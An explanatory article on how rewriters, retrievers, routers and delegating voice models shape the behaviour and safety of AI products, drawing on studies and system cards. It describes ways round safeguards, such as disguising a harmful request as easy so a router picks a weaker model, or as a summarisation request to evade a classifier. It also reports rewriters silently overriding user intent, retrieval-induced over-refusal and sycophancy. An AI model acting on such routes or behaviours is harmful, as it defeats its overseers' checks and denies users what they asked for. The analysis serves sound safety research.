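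Under the diversity instruction, the image model works as intended, because developers train it to follow the prompt and the prompt specifies a Black woman. A safety check on the finished picture would look for things like gore or nudity and find none. The main model could probably have told the user who signed the Constitution, but the image model receives that information only if the rewriter includes it in the prompt. The rewriter's standard therefore determines the output, and no later component is designed to correct it.

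A good check for historical prompts requires some knowledge of the place and date, so it needs a fairly capable model or access to a search engine. Ars Technica suggested that Google could stop inserting diversity when a prompt involves a historical subject, but this could cause new mistakes. For example, a user might ask for a Philadelphia street market in 1787, when the city had a substantial Black population. A rewriter could get this wrong if it treated "historical" as a reason to leave Black people out, or if it handed the choice back to the image model. Present-day scenes raise the same difficulty, as Baum and Villasenor point out with streets in Reykjavik and Tokyo.

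### ChatGPT Images in 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before producing a "well-researched and thought-through" image. For the Constitution request, this mode could look up the signers. It is unknown whether it would do so reliably, because the card's tests cover safety and not historical accuracy.

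OpenAI also trained thinking mode to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. On prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, 6.7% of the images it generated broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 22.0% in the faster instant mode, before other safeguards blocked any. A user with an innocent but borderline request may prefer an altered picture to a refusal, but may not notice the alteration as they would a refusal. The card doesn't explain whether ChatGPT tells the user what it changed.

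Thinking mode is far more elaborate than the older DALL·E 3 rewriter. By June 2026, Microsoft listed its customers' existing DALL·E 3 deployments as non-functional. OpenAI's newer *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that the model keeps the safety foundations of version 2.0, and mentions neither thinking mode nor prompt rewriting.

Ordinary rewriting continues, though. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, the main model automatically revises prompts sent to the image tool. Developers can read the new version in a field named `revised_prompt`, but an app's users see it only if the developer chooses to show it. In the documentation's example, the original prompt asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revision puts the scarf on the otter, though the cat could equally have been holding it, and makes both animals "cute and friendly". These decisions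 are small, but people make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

### From a conversation to a search query

In search, the rewriter usually makes the request shorter. People ask follow-up questions such as "and is it safe for children?", which a search engine can't interpret without the conversation. *Contextualizing Search Queries In-Context Learning for Conversational Rewriting with LLMs* (2025) defines the task as turning such a question into a standalone query.

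OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives examples of how ChatGPT rewrites a user's request. If a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8, ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", which replaces "cancer" with "immunotherapy". After reading the results, it might search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names an experimental drug, so the early results influence the next search.

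The rewriter can also add facts about the user. If someone has told ChatGPT that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for good vegan restaurants there. That helps when the user is choosing their own dinner, but is less helpful when they are taking their parents out. If the product has wrongly stored "user takes warfarin" when it is the user's father who takes it, the error could get into later searches about the user's own health. OpenAI explains how to inspect the sources behind an answer, but not how to see the queries that found them.

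### What the studies measured

Few studies test whether rewriting preserves what the user meant. The closest, *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), concerns chat prompts rather than search queries. It used real conversations in which a user had shown dissatisfaction. A language model rewrote the prompt that led to the bad answer, and a chatbot answered the new prompt. When GPT-4o was the rewriter, chatbot and judge, it rated the new answer better than the original in 73% to 87% of cases, depending on the type of task.

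Human judges then compared 100 rewrites with the originals. They found that 74% strongly preserved the user's intent, 21% did so "somewhat" and 5% did worse. These figures may overstate how well the rewrites preserved intent, because the judges were the paper's authors and knew which version was which.

Most of the rewrites that scored poorly on intent came from writing tasks, mainly where the user had asked for something explicit or inappropriate. The rewriter produced a more respectable request and often changed the intent completely. In one case it recorded the assumption that the user wanted the story to be "interesting or humorous, rather than inappropriate". Its instructions were to keep the user's intent intact, but it followed its trained-in standard about content instead.

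Some developers want a model to change what the user asked for. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) uses a rewriter as a safeguard that makes harmful requests harmless, partly to avoid the over-refusal that stricter filters cause. In its evaluation, a model gives each rewrite a single score out of ten for safety, relevance and usefulness, and the rewrite has to be faithful only to the benign parts of the request. This score can't distinguish a safe, faithful rewrite from a very safe but somewhat less faithful one.

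Models that write search queries can instead make answers less safe. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that search agents, which write their own queries over several rounds, were more likely to produce harmful answers than the same kind of model without search. A model that would normally refuse to explain how to track someone without their consent might collect court cases and summarise the methods. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that models trained by trial and error to search wrote less safe queries than their instruction-trained versions.

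*SafeSearch* also tested a remedy, which was to reward safe queries and penalise unsafe ones during training, as well as scoring the final answer. On three sets of harmful requests, harmfulness fell by over 90%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of an agent trained only to be useful. The model had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the effect may not be as large in large products. But the result suggests that a query-writer drifts towards unsafe queries when it is rewarded only for finding answers. *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search* (2026) generates candidate queries by instructing the rewriter only to make the user's last statement "more complete".

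None of these studies measured whether rewriting changes the slant of a question, and there seems to be little or no published work that does. A rewriter might turn "Why are seed oils bad for you?" into "seed oils health effects", which drops the user's premise, or into "evidence seed oils are harmful", which searches for support for it. A researcher could test this at fairly low cost by having people label the slant of a few hundred loaded questions before and after rewriting, then counting how often it changed. Without such a test, a developer could train its main model to challenge false premises without knowing that its rewriter was producing searches for pages that support them.

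## Retrievers and the sources they choose

After a rewriter writes a search query, the retriever selects the documents the main model will read. It is trained for relevance, so it doesn't learn to refuse requests, balance viewpoints or favor better sources unless the developer builds that in.

### How a retriever learns what is relevant

An embedder is a model that turns passages and queries into vectors. The product copies the few passages whose vectors are closest to the query's into the main model's prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some retrievers don't use vectors. BM25, a long-established one, scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

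An embedder learns relevance by contrast. For each training query q, the developer supplies a passage d⁺ that suits it and one or more passages d⁻ that don't, then adjusts the embedder to reduce this loss:

loss = −log [ e^(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / (e^(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(q, d⁻)/τ)) ]

The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.05 and there is one unsuitable passage. If both passages score 0.8, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the unsuitable passage's score to 0.6, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

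A retriever learns its standard from the people who pick suitable passages for its training. If they choose by subject alone, it learns nothing about quality. A retriever set to return five passages returns five even when the fifth is poor. Developers can add a minimum score, a list of trusted sites or a second model that re-ranks the results for quality. They also choose the collection the retriever searches. A product that draws on posts from X, as xAI's Grok does, starts with very different material from one that searches medical journals.

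Some embedders are retrained versions of chat models that already had safety training. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) found that the refusals carry over poorly. The study tested six retrievers on a mix of Wikipedia passages and 520 harmful ones, each written by a language model to match one of 520 harmful requests. The best retriever, LLM2Vec, ranked the matching passage first for 61% of the requests. LLM2Vec and another retriever, Promptriever, both started from safety-trained models, and their top result was a harmful passage of some kind for 99% of the requests.

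Passages written on request are probably easier to match than real web pages, so these rates may be too high for the open web. Retrievers that did well on harmless trivia questions generally did well on the harmful ones too, as expected if both depend on the same skill. The exception was an older retriever, DPR, which ranked the matching harmful passage first only 16% of the time, though it did slightly better than one of the other retrievers on harmless questions.

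### When safe pages lead to unsafe answers

BehnamGhader and colleagues deliberately put harmful text in the collection, but An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, used ordinary Wikipedia. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best matches BM25 found among some 20 million paragraphs. A safety classifier judged the answers. With documents, eight of the models gave far more unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

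Dangerous material in Wikipedia doesn't seem to explain the unsafe answers. When An and colleagues had two models check the retrieved paragraphs, 94.7% of the sets contained no harmful answer. This table gives the share of unsafe answers for four of the eleven models.

| Main model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
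| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents are much worse, but they are rare. For Llama-3-8B the total is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

so about four-fifths of its unsafe answers followed safe documents. Gemma-7B seems to get safer with documents, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents held nothing relevant.

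In the answers An and colleagues examined, models sometimes used harmless facts for harmful purposes. One used a document about police using GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, the model added dangerous details from its training, although it had been told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training didn't cover summarising documents. However, their comparison can't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the instruction to use only them, because the models got both at once.

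*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separates some of the possible causes. It tests five open models on 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer, giving them no documents, documents that include the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless articles. Every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer. When the documents were only on topic, three models gave unsafe answers at about their no-document rate or below it, while Phi-4 stayed slightly above its rate and Qwen-2.5-7B clearly above. The models were safest with random articles, so a longer prompt alone isn't enough to cause the unsafe answers. Some of that safety is shallow, though, because the models often said only that the documents lacked the information and didn't object to the request.

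This result partly contradicts An and colleagues. Safe documents can still make a model less safe, but in this test the effect depended heavily on the model.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models real web pages to fetch and scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 with no page, 2.66 with a relevant page and 1.72 with an irrelevant one. Even pages that argued against the harmful behaviour raised the average to 2.25. One model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote one when given a page for fire wardens about evacuation and reporting. The page contained no threat, so the model must have supplied the text.

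The two 2026 studies agree better when compared model by model. In both, on-topic pages without a harmful answer had a large effect on Qwen-2.5-7B, almost none on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Gemma-3-12B. The main model's training seems to determine whether a page on a dangerous subject loosens its refusals. Nawal and colleagues also tested six closed models. The opposing pages raised all six models' scores, but by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are older models, and current ones may behave differently.

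The order of events also matters. When the model fetched the page for a harmless request and only then received the harmful one, the average for the open models fell from 2.66 to 2.44. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it. Consistent with this, *SafeSearch* found that systems that always retrieve are typically more harmful than agents that can choose not to search.

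Screening the pages alone didn't work well here. A safety classifier flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled the harmful behaviour. When given the request and the page together, it caught 86.1% of the harmful pairs and wrongly flagged none of 488 harmless ones, but this depended on the request being openly harmful. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, the detection rate fell to 35.0%.

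Retrieval can also make the main model too cautious. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved passages can make models refuse harmless questions. A historian who asks about wartime propaganda could get a refusal because the retriever correctly returned examples of it.

### How an embedder's bias reaches the answer

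A retriever can also tilt an answer without any harmful content. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked questions that had at least two acceptable answers. Some asked for a public figure, such as a famous athlete, and could be answered with a man or a woman. Others offered a liberal and a conservative position on a political issue. They scored each component from −1 (all men, or all liberal) to 1 (all women, or all conservative), and described the whole system with this relation:

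R_b = s·E_b + L_b + ε

- R_b is the bias of the system's answers when the main model has a retrieved document.
- E_b is the embedder's bias, measured on the top document it retrieves. It includes any bias in the collection.
- L_b is the main model's bias when it has no document.
- s is the sensitivity, or how much of a change in the embedder's bias reaches the answers. At 0 the main model ignores the change, and at 1 it passes all of it on.
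- ε covers everything else, such as documents that are irrelevant or of poor quality.

To test how an embedder's bias relates to bias in the answers, the researchers retrained a small embedder with the contrastive method described above, marking passages about women or with conservative views as suitable. For each topic, they then connected 20 embedders of varying bias to six main models. In every case, the answers' bias rose roughly linearly with the embedder's.

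A neutral embedder usually didn't produce neutral answers. All six main models favoured men, so the embedder had to favour women to balance them. For the three Llama models, this took an embedder score between 0.32 and 0.38. On politics, the score needed was 0.04 for the largest Llama model, 0.53 for Mistral and −0.22 for one of the Gemma models. A single embedder therefore can't balance every main model in a product that lets users switch between them.

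The figures for the largest Llama model also show how much ε can matter. Its political bias was −0.81 without documents. With the original embedder, which scored −0.43, the system scored −0.47, and it reached zero when the embedder scored 0.04. A line through those two points has a slope of about 1, which gives

0 ≈ 1 × 0.04 − 0.81 + ε, so ε ≈ 0.77

This is a rough estimate, but ε is nearly as large as the model's own bias, so it can't be treated as small random noise. Giving the model any document and telling it to base its choice on that document seems to have moved its answers far towards the centre. A company that measured only E_b and L_b would have missed this shift.

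Kim and colleagues recommend biasing the embedder in the opposite direction to the main model. This takes little compute, because their embedder had 109 million parameters and could offset the bias of a main model with 405 billion, and it reduced retrieval quality only slightly. The drawback is that the system balances its answers by retrieving documents tilted to one side. Users who follow the links would see this, and a developer might struggle to defend it in public. The labels behind the political results are also rather uncertain, since even human judges agreed only 64% of the time on whether a document leaned left, right or neither.

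### Rocks and glue, May 2024

In May 2024, Google began showing US users AI Overviews, generated summaries that appear above its search results. Odd answers soon spread on social media. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed that the feature was producing advice to eat one to three rocks a day, which came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Fortune (2024) quoted another answer that recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce to hold the cheese on.

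Google explained in a post, *AI Overviews*, that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so there were few serious pages on the subject. A geological software company had republished the Onion article, and Google said the overview linked to it "faithfully". The article was fine as satire and relevant to the question. The fault lay partly in selection, since no rule excluded the article or prevented an overview from appearing for that question, and partly in the main model's reading, since it presented the joke as advice.

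The advice to use glue came from a discussion forum, part of what Google called sarcastic or "troll-y" content. The source was bad advice, the retriever selected it because it matched the question, and the main model did not detect that it was a joke. A change at any of these three points could have prevented the error.

A later version of the glue answer is easier to diagnose. After Google suppressed the original, 9to5Google reported that searching for how much glue to add to pizza brought the recommendation back, citing news articles about the first mistake. Those articles were accurate and relevant, but the system mistook their quotations of bad advice for advice, so the main fault was in how it read them.

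Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including limiting satire and user-generated content, getting better at detecting nonsensical queries, and restricting overviews for queries where they hadn't been helpful. Most of the changes it listed concern which sources to use or whether to answer at all, standards that relevance training leaves out. Google had built AI Overviews to show only information backed by top web results, but the rock answer arguably met that standard.

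Google also complained, fairly, that many of the shared screenshots were fake. It reported a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. But that figure covers violations such as harmful or obscene material, so it gives little indication of how often the summaries were wrong.

### Health answers in 2026

The Guardian article *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that Google had removed some AI Overviews on health questions that people really ask, after the newspaper found false and misleading information in them. Experts called one overview's false information about liver function tests "dangerous" and "alarming". Google has described its AI Overviews as "helpful" and "reliable".

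The fault in the liver case is hard to locate. A wrong summary of a blood test could come from a bad page, from a good page about a different group of patients, or from a main model that left out a qualification. Outsiders would need both the summary and the pages behind it to tell which. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues more generally that when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform, so independent researchers can't measure the damage.

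Another complaint, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, was that disclaimers didn't appear when Google first showed users medical advice, and came below the overview in smaller, lighter type. Google didn't deny this, but says the overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. If this is a fault, it lies in how the product displays the answer, so better sources or a more careful main model wouldn't fix it.

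### The case for retrieval

Developers have good reason to use retrieval, which performs better overall than its viral mistakes suggest. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages supported 89% of them. The cited sites were also more credible than the ordinary first-page results shown beside the overviews.

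The linked sources don't support the remaining 11% of claims, though the main model may have added something true from its own training. Better sources might not help much, because Xu and Iqbal found that source quality and fidelity to the sources were largely independent.

AI Overviews may serve medical questions less well than trending topics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared the sources behind Google's medical overviews with the top five ordinary results for the same questions. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results. They relied more on commercial health publishers, while the ordinary results included more academic health systems and government services. This conflicts with the finding on credibility, but the two studies used different questions and comparisons, and the second is the better guide for medical questions. Both found that AI Overviews choose sources quite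 differently from ordinary search, although Google said in 2024 that the feature was integrated with its core ranking systems.

Retrieval greatly improves accuracy in controlled tests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five models on a set of harmless questions. The models answered between 4% and 10% correctly on their own, and between 82% and 92% when the documents contained the answer. Accuracy was only between 20% and 33% when the documents held less of the evidence and included distractions, so much of the benefit depends on what the retriever selects. In a study by An and colleagues, retrieval also made one kind of attack harder, because prompts optimised to break a model's safety training mostly stopped working once the model had documents to read.

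None of this contradicts the safety results, because safety tests are meant to catch correct answers to harmful questions. When the documents contained the answer, the same five models answered between 41% and 91% of harmful questions correctly, up from between 6% and 26% without documents. A developer can reasonably accept that risk to get better answers, and reduce it with other safeguards, but it can't judge the risk from tests of the main model alone. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe when given documents containing the answer, so a developer that compared the models without retrieval could have picked the wrong one.

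## Routers and models that hand work to other models

A router chooses a model before any model has replied, so the one that answers may not be the one that did best in a safety test. In delegation, a model already talking to the user passes part of the task to another model and uses the result. Either arrangement can change the standard a user encounters mid-conversation.

### What a router reads and optimises

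OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes in some detail the router released with the GPT-5 models in August 2025. The router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which worked through them at length before answering. It chose between them based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models themselves, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct.

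OpenAI hasn't published a formula, but a simple router of this kind picks the model m with the highest value of

q(m, x) − λ·c(m)

Here q is the predicted quality of m's answer to message x, c is the cost of running m, and λ is the weight the developer gives to cost. Suppose the router predicts a quality of 0.80 for a small model on the warfarin question and 0.86 for a large one, at costs of 1 and 5. With λ at 0.01, the router picks the large model, which scores 0.81 against 0.79. If the developer raises λ to 0.02 to save money, the router picks the small model, which scores 0.78 against 0.76. Neither model has changed, but a worried son or daughter who asks the question now gets an answer that follows the small model's pattern of warnings and refusals.

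A behavioural standard affects this choice only if it affects q. Correctness is part of a standard, but the other two signals mostly measure what users like. People may prefer a flattering answer or switch away from a model that refuses them, so a router trained on those signals could learn to avoid the stricter model. This is a possible effect of the method rather than a finding about ChatGPT.

OpenAI tested both GPT-5 models with known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. On requests about non-violent crime, the reasoning model avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time and the fast model 93.4%, so the fast model failed about thirteen times as often. An attacker therefore had a reason to make a harmful request look easy, so that the router would send it to the fast model. The two models were close on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The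 reasoning model scored 0.040 and the fast model 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the older GPT-4o (lower is better).

### When the allowance runs out

GPT-5 users could also change models in the middle of a conversation, because a mini version of each model took over once they reached a usage limit. OpenAI tested the reasoning model and its mini version on short factual questions without web access. The full model got 55% right and 40% wrong, leaving about 5% unanswered. The mini version got 22% right and 26% wrong, leaving about half unanswered. A user who reached the limit would therefore have switched to a model that was much more likely to admit it didn't know an answer, and might not have known why.

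ChatGPT still switches some users to another model when they reach a usage limit. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that subscribers on the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking, a model from the previous family. OpenAI has removed at least one other switch of this kind. Since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, Plus and Pro users who reach their voice limit no longer drop to a smaller voice model.

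An older model can score higher on safety tests than its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the score on difficult prompts about gore fell from 0.867 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.703 for its successor, and the score on sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806. Both drops were statistically significant. OpenAI ran these tests without the product's other safeguards, and it applies an extra one to sexual content, so the change users noticed may have been smaller than the drop in scores.

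### ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. Windows Report's *ChatGPT to Route Sensitive Conversations to Reasoning Models* reported that OpenAI chose these models because it had trained them to apply safety rules more carefully.

Later that month, users noticed that models they hadn't selected were answering some of their messages. The Decoder reported that one user had documented a switch and others had confirmed similar results. A technical review by a user called Lex found that harmless emotional or personal prompts often triggered the switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Users also identified two model names. "gpt-5-chat-safety" seemed to take the emotional messages, and "gpt-5-a-t-mini" seemed to take requests for something possibly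 illegal.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that ChatGPT was switching models, but did not confirm the models' names. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted on 28 September, he said OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system". When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to take extra care. Switching happened message by message and was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Turley compared this to the existing routing of hard questions, and said the goal was "to always deliver answers aligned with our Model Spec".

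By that account, the router was a way to make several models follow one document. The account also implies that some of the models users could choose fell short of the document on sensitive topics, since otherwise there would have been little reason to switch models.

OpenAI's own scores support switching people in distress to a reasoning model in September, but not after the company replaced its default model on 3 October. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes a difficult test of conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version of GPT-5 Instant, the default model, scored 0.251 and GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.466. The October replacement for the default scored 0.944. More than 170 mental health experts had contributed to that update, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. If OpenAI had left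 its routing rule unchanged after the update, the router would have sent people in distress to a model that scored about half as high as the default.

The public argument was mostly about whether users were told about the switching and could refuse it. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying users objected that they couldn't turn it off and often couldn't tell when it happened. One called the menu of models "basically UI theater". According to The Decoder, other critics found the system patronising and thought it blurred the line between child safety and general restrictions on adults.

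The critics were right about notice. ChatGPT would name the model if asked, but users had to suspect a switch before they would think of asking, and someone who merely felt that ChatGPT had turned cold might blame themselves. A prominent message could do harm too, if it told a distressed person that the system had moved them to a stricter model. A small label with the model's name under every answer would avoid most of that. (Anthropic's fallbacks for Claude, which a safety classifier triggers, raise the same question of notice.)

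OpenAI had a better case for not offering users a choice. People in crisis may prefer a model that agrees with them, so those most at risk might be the first to opt out. But this argument is about acute distress, which was the reason OpenAI originally announced for rerouting conversations. It hardly justifies overriding an adult's choice of model because they asked ChatGPT whether it was conscious.

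### The gap between sibling models

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, with a setting called Auto that routed each message to one or the other. OpenAI ran the same safety tests on both models. A grading model judged the responses, and each score is the share that didn't break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built the tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use.

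If Thinking scores T, Instant scores I, and the router sends a share r of the conversations to Thinking without regard to which model would do better, the expected score of the mix is

S(r) = rT + (1 − r)I

| Test | Instant only | 25% to Thinking | 50% to Thinking | 75% to Thinking | Thinking only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.883 | 0.833 | 0.784 | 0.734 | 0.684 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.785 |
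| Self-harm (intent) | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.934 | 0.946 | 0.958 |

Sending half the conversations to Thinking raises the failure rate on mental health from 11.7% to 21.7% but lowers it on self-harm from 9.1% to 6.7%. No single share of conversations sent to Thinking is best for all three tests, which cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it). A router that put all "sensitive" messages in one category and sent them to Thinking would lower the failure rate by 5 points on self-harm but raise it by 20 on mental health and 16 on emotional reliance.

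A router that could separate the topics would send self-harm to Thinking and the rest to Instant. But someone in a manic episode may also talk about suicide, and the scores then favor Instant for the mania and Thinking for the talk of suicide.

The formula also assumes that the router chooses blindly within a topic, which a good router shouldn't do. Out of 1,000 mental-health conversations like those in the test, Instant would fail on 117 and Thinking on 316. Suppose the two models never failed on the same conversation. A router that split the conversations evenly would then have no failures if it always chose well and 433 if it always chose badly. The routed score could therefore be anywhere between 0.567 and 1, compared with 0.784 for a blind even split. Scores for the separate models can't narrow that range much, so OpenAI would have to score the answers that users get after the router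 has chosen.

These scores also miss some of what users complained about, because a cold or useless reply passes as long as it breaks no policy. The test conversations were typically very long and contained bad replies from past models, which may have worsened one model's replies more than the other's. In OpenAI's early trials with live users, both GPT-5.1 models seemed to do slightly better on mental health than the models they replaced, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the difference.

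### How ChatGPT chooses a model in late 2026

OpenAI intended the GPT-5 router to spare people from choosing among models in a menu. Within days of the launch, the company added "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings, as Zeff (2025) reported in *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated*. By March 2026, according to The Decoder, it had moved the automatic option into a "Configure" menu, where users could turn it on. The Decoder described the routing system as a long-standing sore spot.

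By late November 2026, paying users mostly chose the reasoning level themselves, using a slider that ran from Instant through Medium and High to Extra High, which only some plans included. When they selected GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol powered every level, so the slider changed only how long the model thought. A larger model, GPT-6 Astra, powered a separate Pro option. Using one model across the slider probably makes behavior more consistent than it was with GPT-5.1, whose Instant and Thinking models OpenAI scored separately. The levels could still differ, because a model may follow a rule after long reasoning but miss it when it answers at once.

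Some automatic routing remains. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says that ChatGPT can add reasoning while a user has Instant selected, controlled by a setting called "Higher intelligence". The extra reasoning may use part of the user's allowance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes routing controls that administrators at large organisations and universities may have, so the answers an employee gets can depend on a setting an administrator chose.

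Free users and those on the cheaper Go plan get a smaller model called Luna. It is unclear which version they get, because AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained* noted in October that OpenAI's help page named GPT-5.6 Luna while its release notes and pricing page named GPT-6 Luna. Whether people get Sol or Luna now depends more on what they pay than on what they ask. OpenAI does test the two together, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers mental health, jailbreaks and replies to users under 18.

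It is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models on emotional topics. OpenAI doesn't mention switching in its help page on model selection, though it does say there that risky biology and cybersecurity requests may face refusals or extra checks. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) doesn't mention it either, and attributes OpenAI's progress to retraining and to short safety notes from earlier chats. OpenAI may have ended the practice once its default models improved. But users had to discover the 2025 system for themselves, so the help page's omission is weak evidence that switching has ended.

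### Delegation in GPT-Live

The first version of ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, another wrote a reply and a third read it aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that information could be lost between them. The next version, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model but had to wait for the user to stop talking.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched on 8 July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. Many times a second, it decides whether to talk, keep listening, interrupt or use a tool. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live hands the task to a text model and keeps the conversation going until the result arrives. At launch, the text model was GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.5 Thinking, depending on the user's setting. Since September, users whose plans include GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra have been able to choose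 those models instead.

A router drops out once it has chosen, but GPT-Live stays between the user and the text model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), delegated work "will reflect the safety training of the underlying model" that does it. Suppose the user asks the warfarin question aloud:

1. GPT-Live decides whether to delegate. If it answers alone, the text model's training plays no part.
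2. If it delegates, the text model receives the task and some context, which may or may not make clear that the patient is the user's father.
3. The text model works out an answer under its own standard.
4. GPT-Live turns that answer into speech, and may shorten it.

OpenAI's statement covers only the text model's work. The decision to delegate, the hand-over and the spoken version depend on GPT-Live and the software that connects it to the text model.

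Answers may be shortened when one model hands work to another. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), published when the company opened the voice model to outside developers in September, includes sample code that connects it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The code instructs Codex to "Reply in two short spoken sentences". That length suits a question about software, but a careful answer about warfarin and ginkgo might lose its advice to call a pharmacist.

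OpenAI designed GPT-Live to murmur "mhmm" or "yeah" while people talk. If a user describes a plan to stop taking their medication, GPT-Live could give an encouraging "yeah" before the text model has received the question.

Outside developers can also choose the model that does the delegated work. OpenAI suggests pairing GPT-Live-1 with a small model for tasks such as scheduling and with Astra for complex customer problems. The chosen model can also come from another company, so a caller could hear one voice give answers that follow two companies' standards in one phone call. The Model Spec's recent rule against handing forbidden work to another model would still apply to GPT-Live, but it can't make up for poor safety training in the model that receives permitted work.

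### How OpenAI tested GPT-Live

OpenAI used different setups for different parts of its safety assessment. It ran the scored tests with delegation, to match the product. Its red-teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, worked without system-level safeguards, which isolates the effect of the models' own training. Its Safety Advisory Group considered the two GPT-Live models without delegation when it concluded that neither could plausibly reach the "High" level of dangerous capability.

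Each choice is defensible. Red-teaming without safeguards, for example, is a tougher test than ordinary use. But the capability judgement doesn't describe the product people talk to, because at launch GPT-Live could delegate to GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI does treat as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says the text model's safeguards still apply when GPT-Live delegates to it, and that automated monitors can interrupt or end a dangerous call. Checking this would require attacking the voice model, the text model and the monitors together, and OpenAI doesn't report such a test in the card.

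The scored tests used two sets of difficult prompts, one from recordings that users had agreed to share and one that OpenAI generated. On the users' recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored higher than Advanced Voice Mode on illicit behaviour (0.97 versus 0.74) and self-harm (0.96 versus 0.89), but lower on emotional reliance (0.82 versus 0.88).

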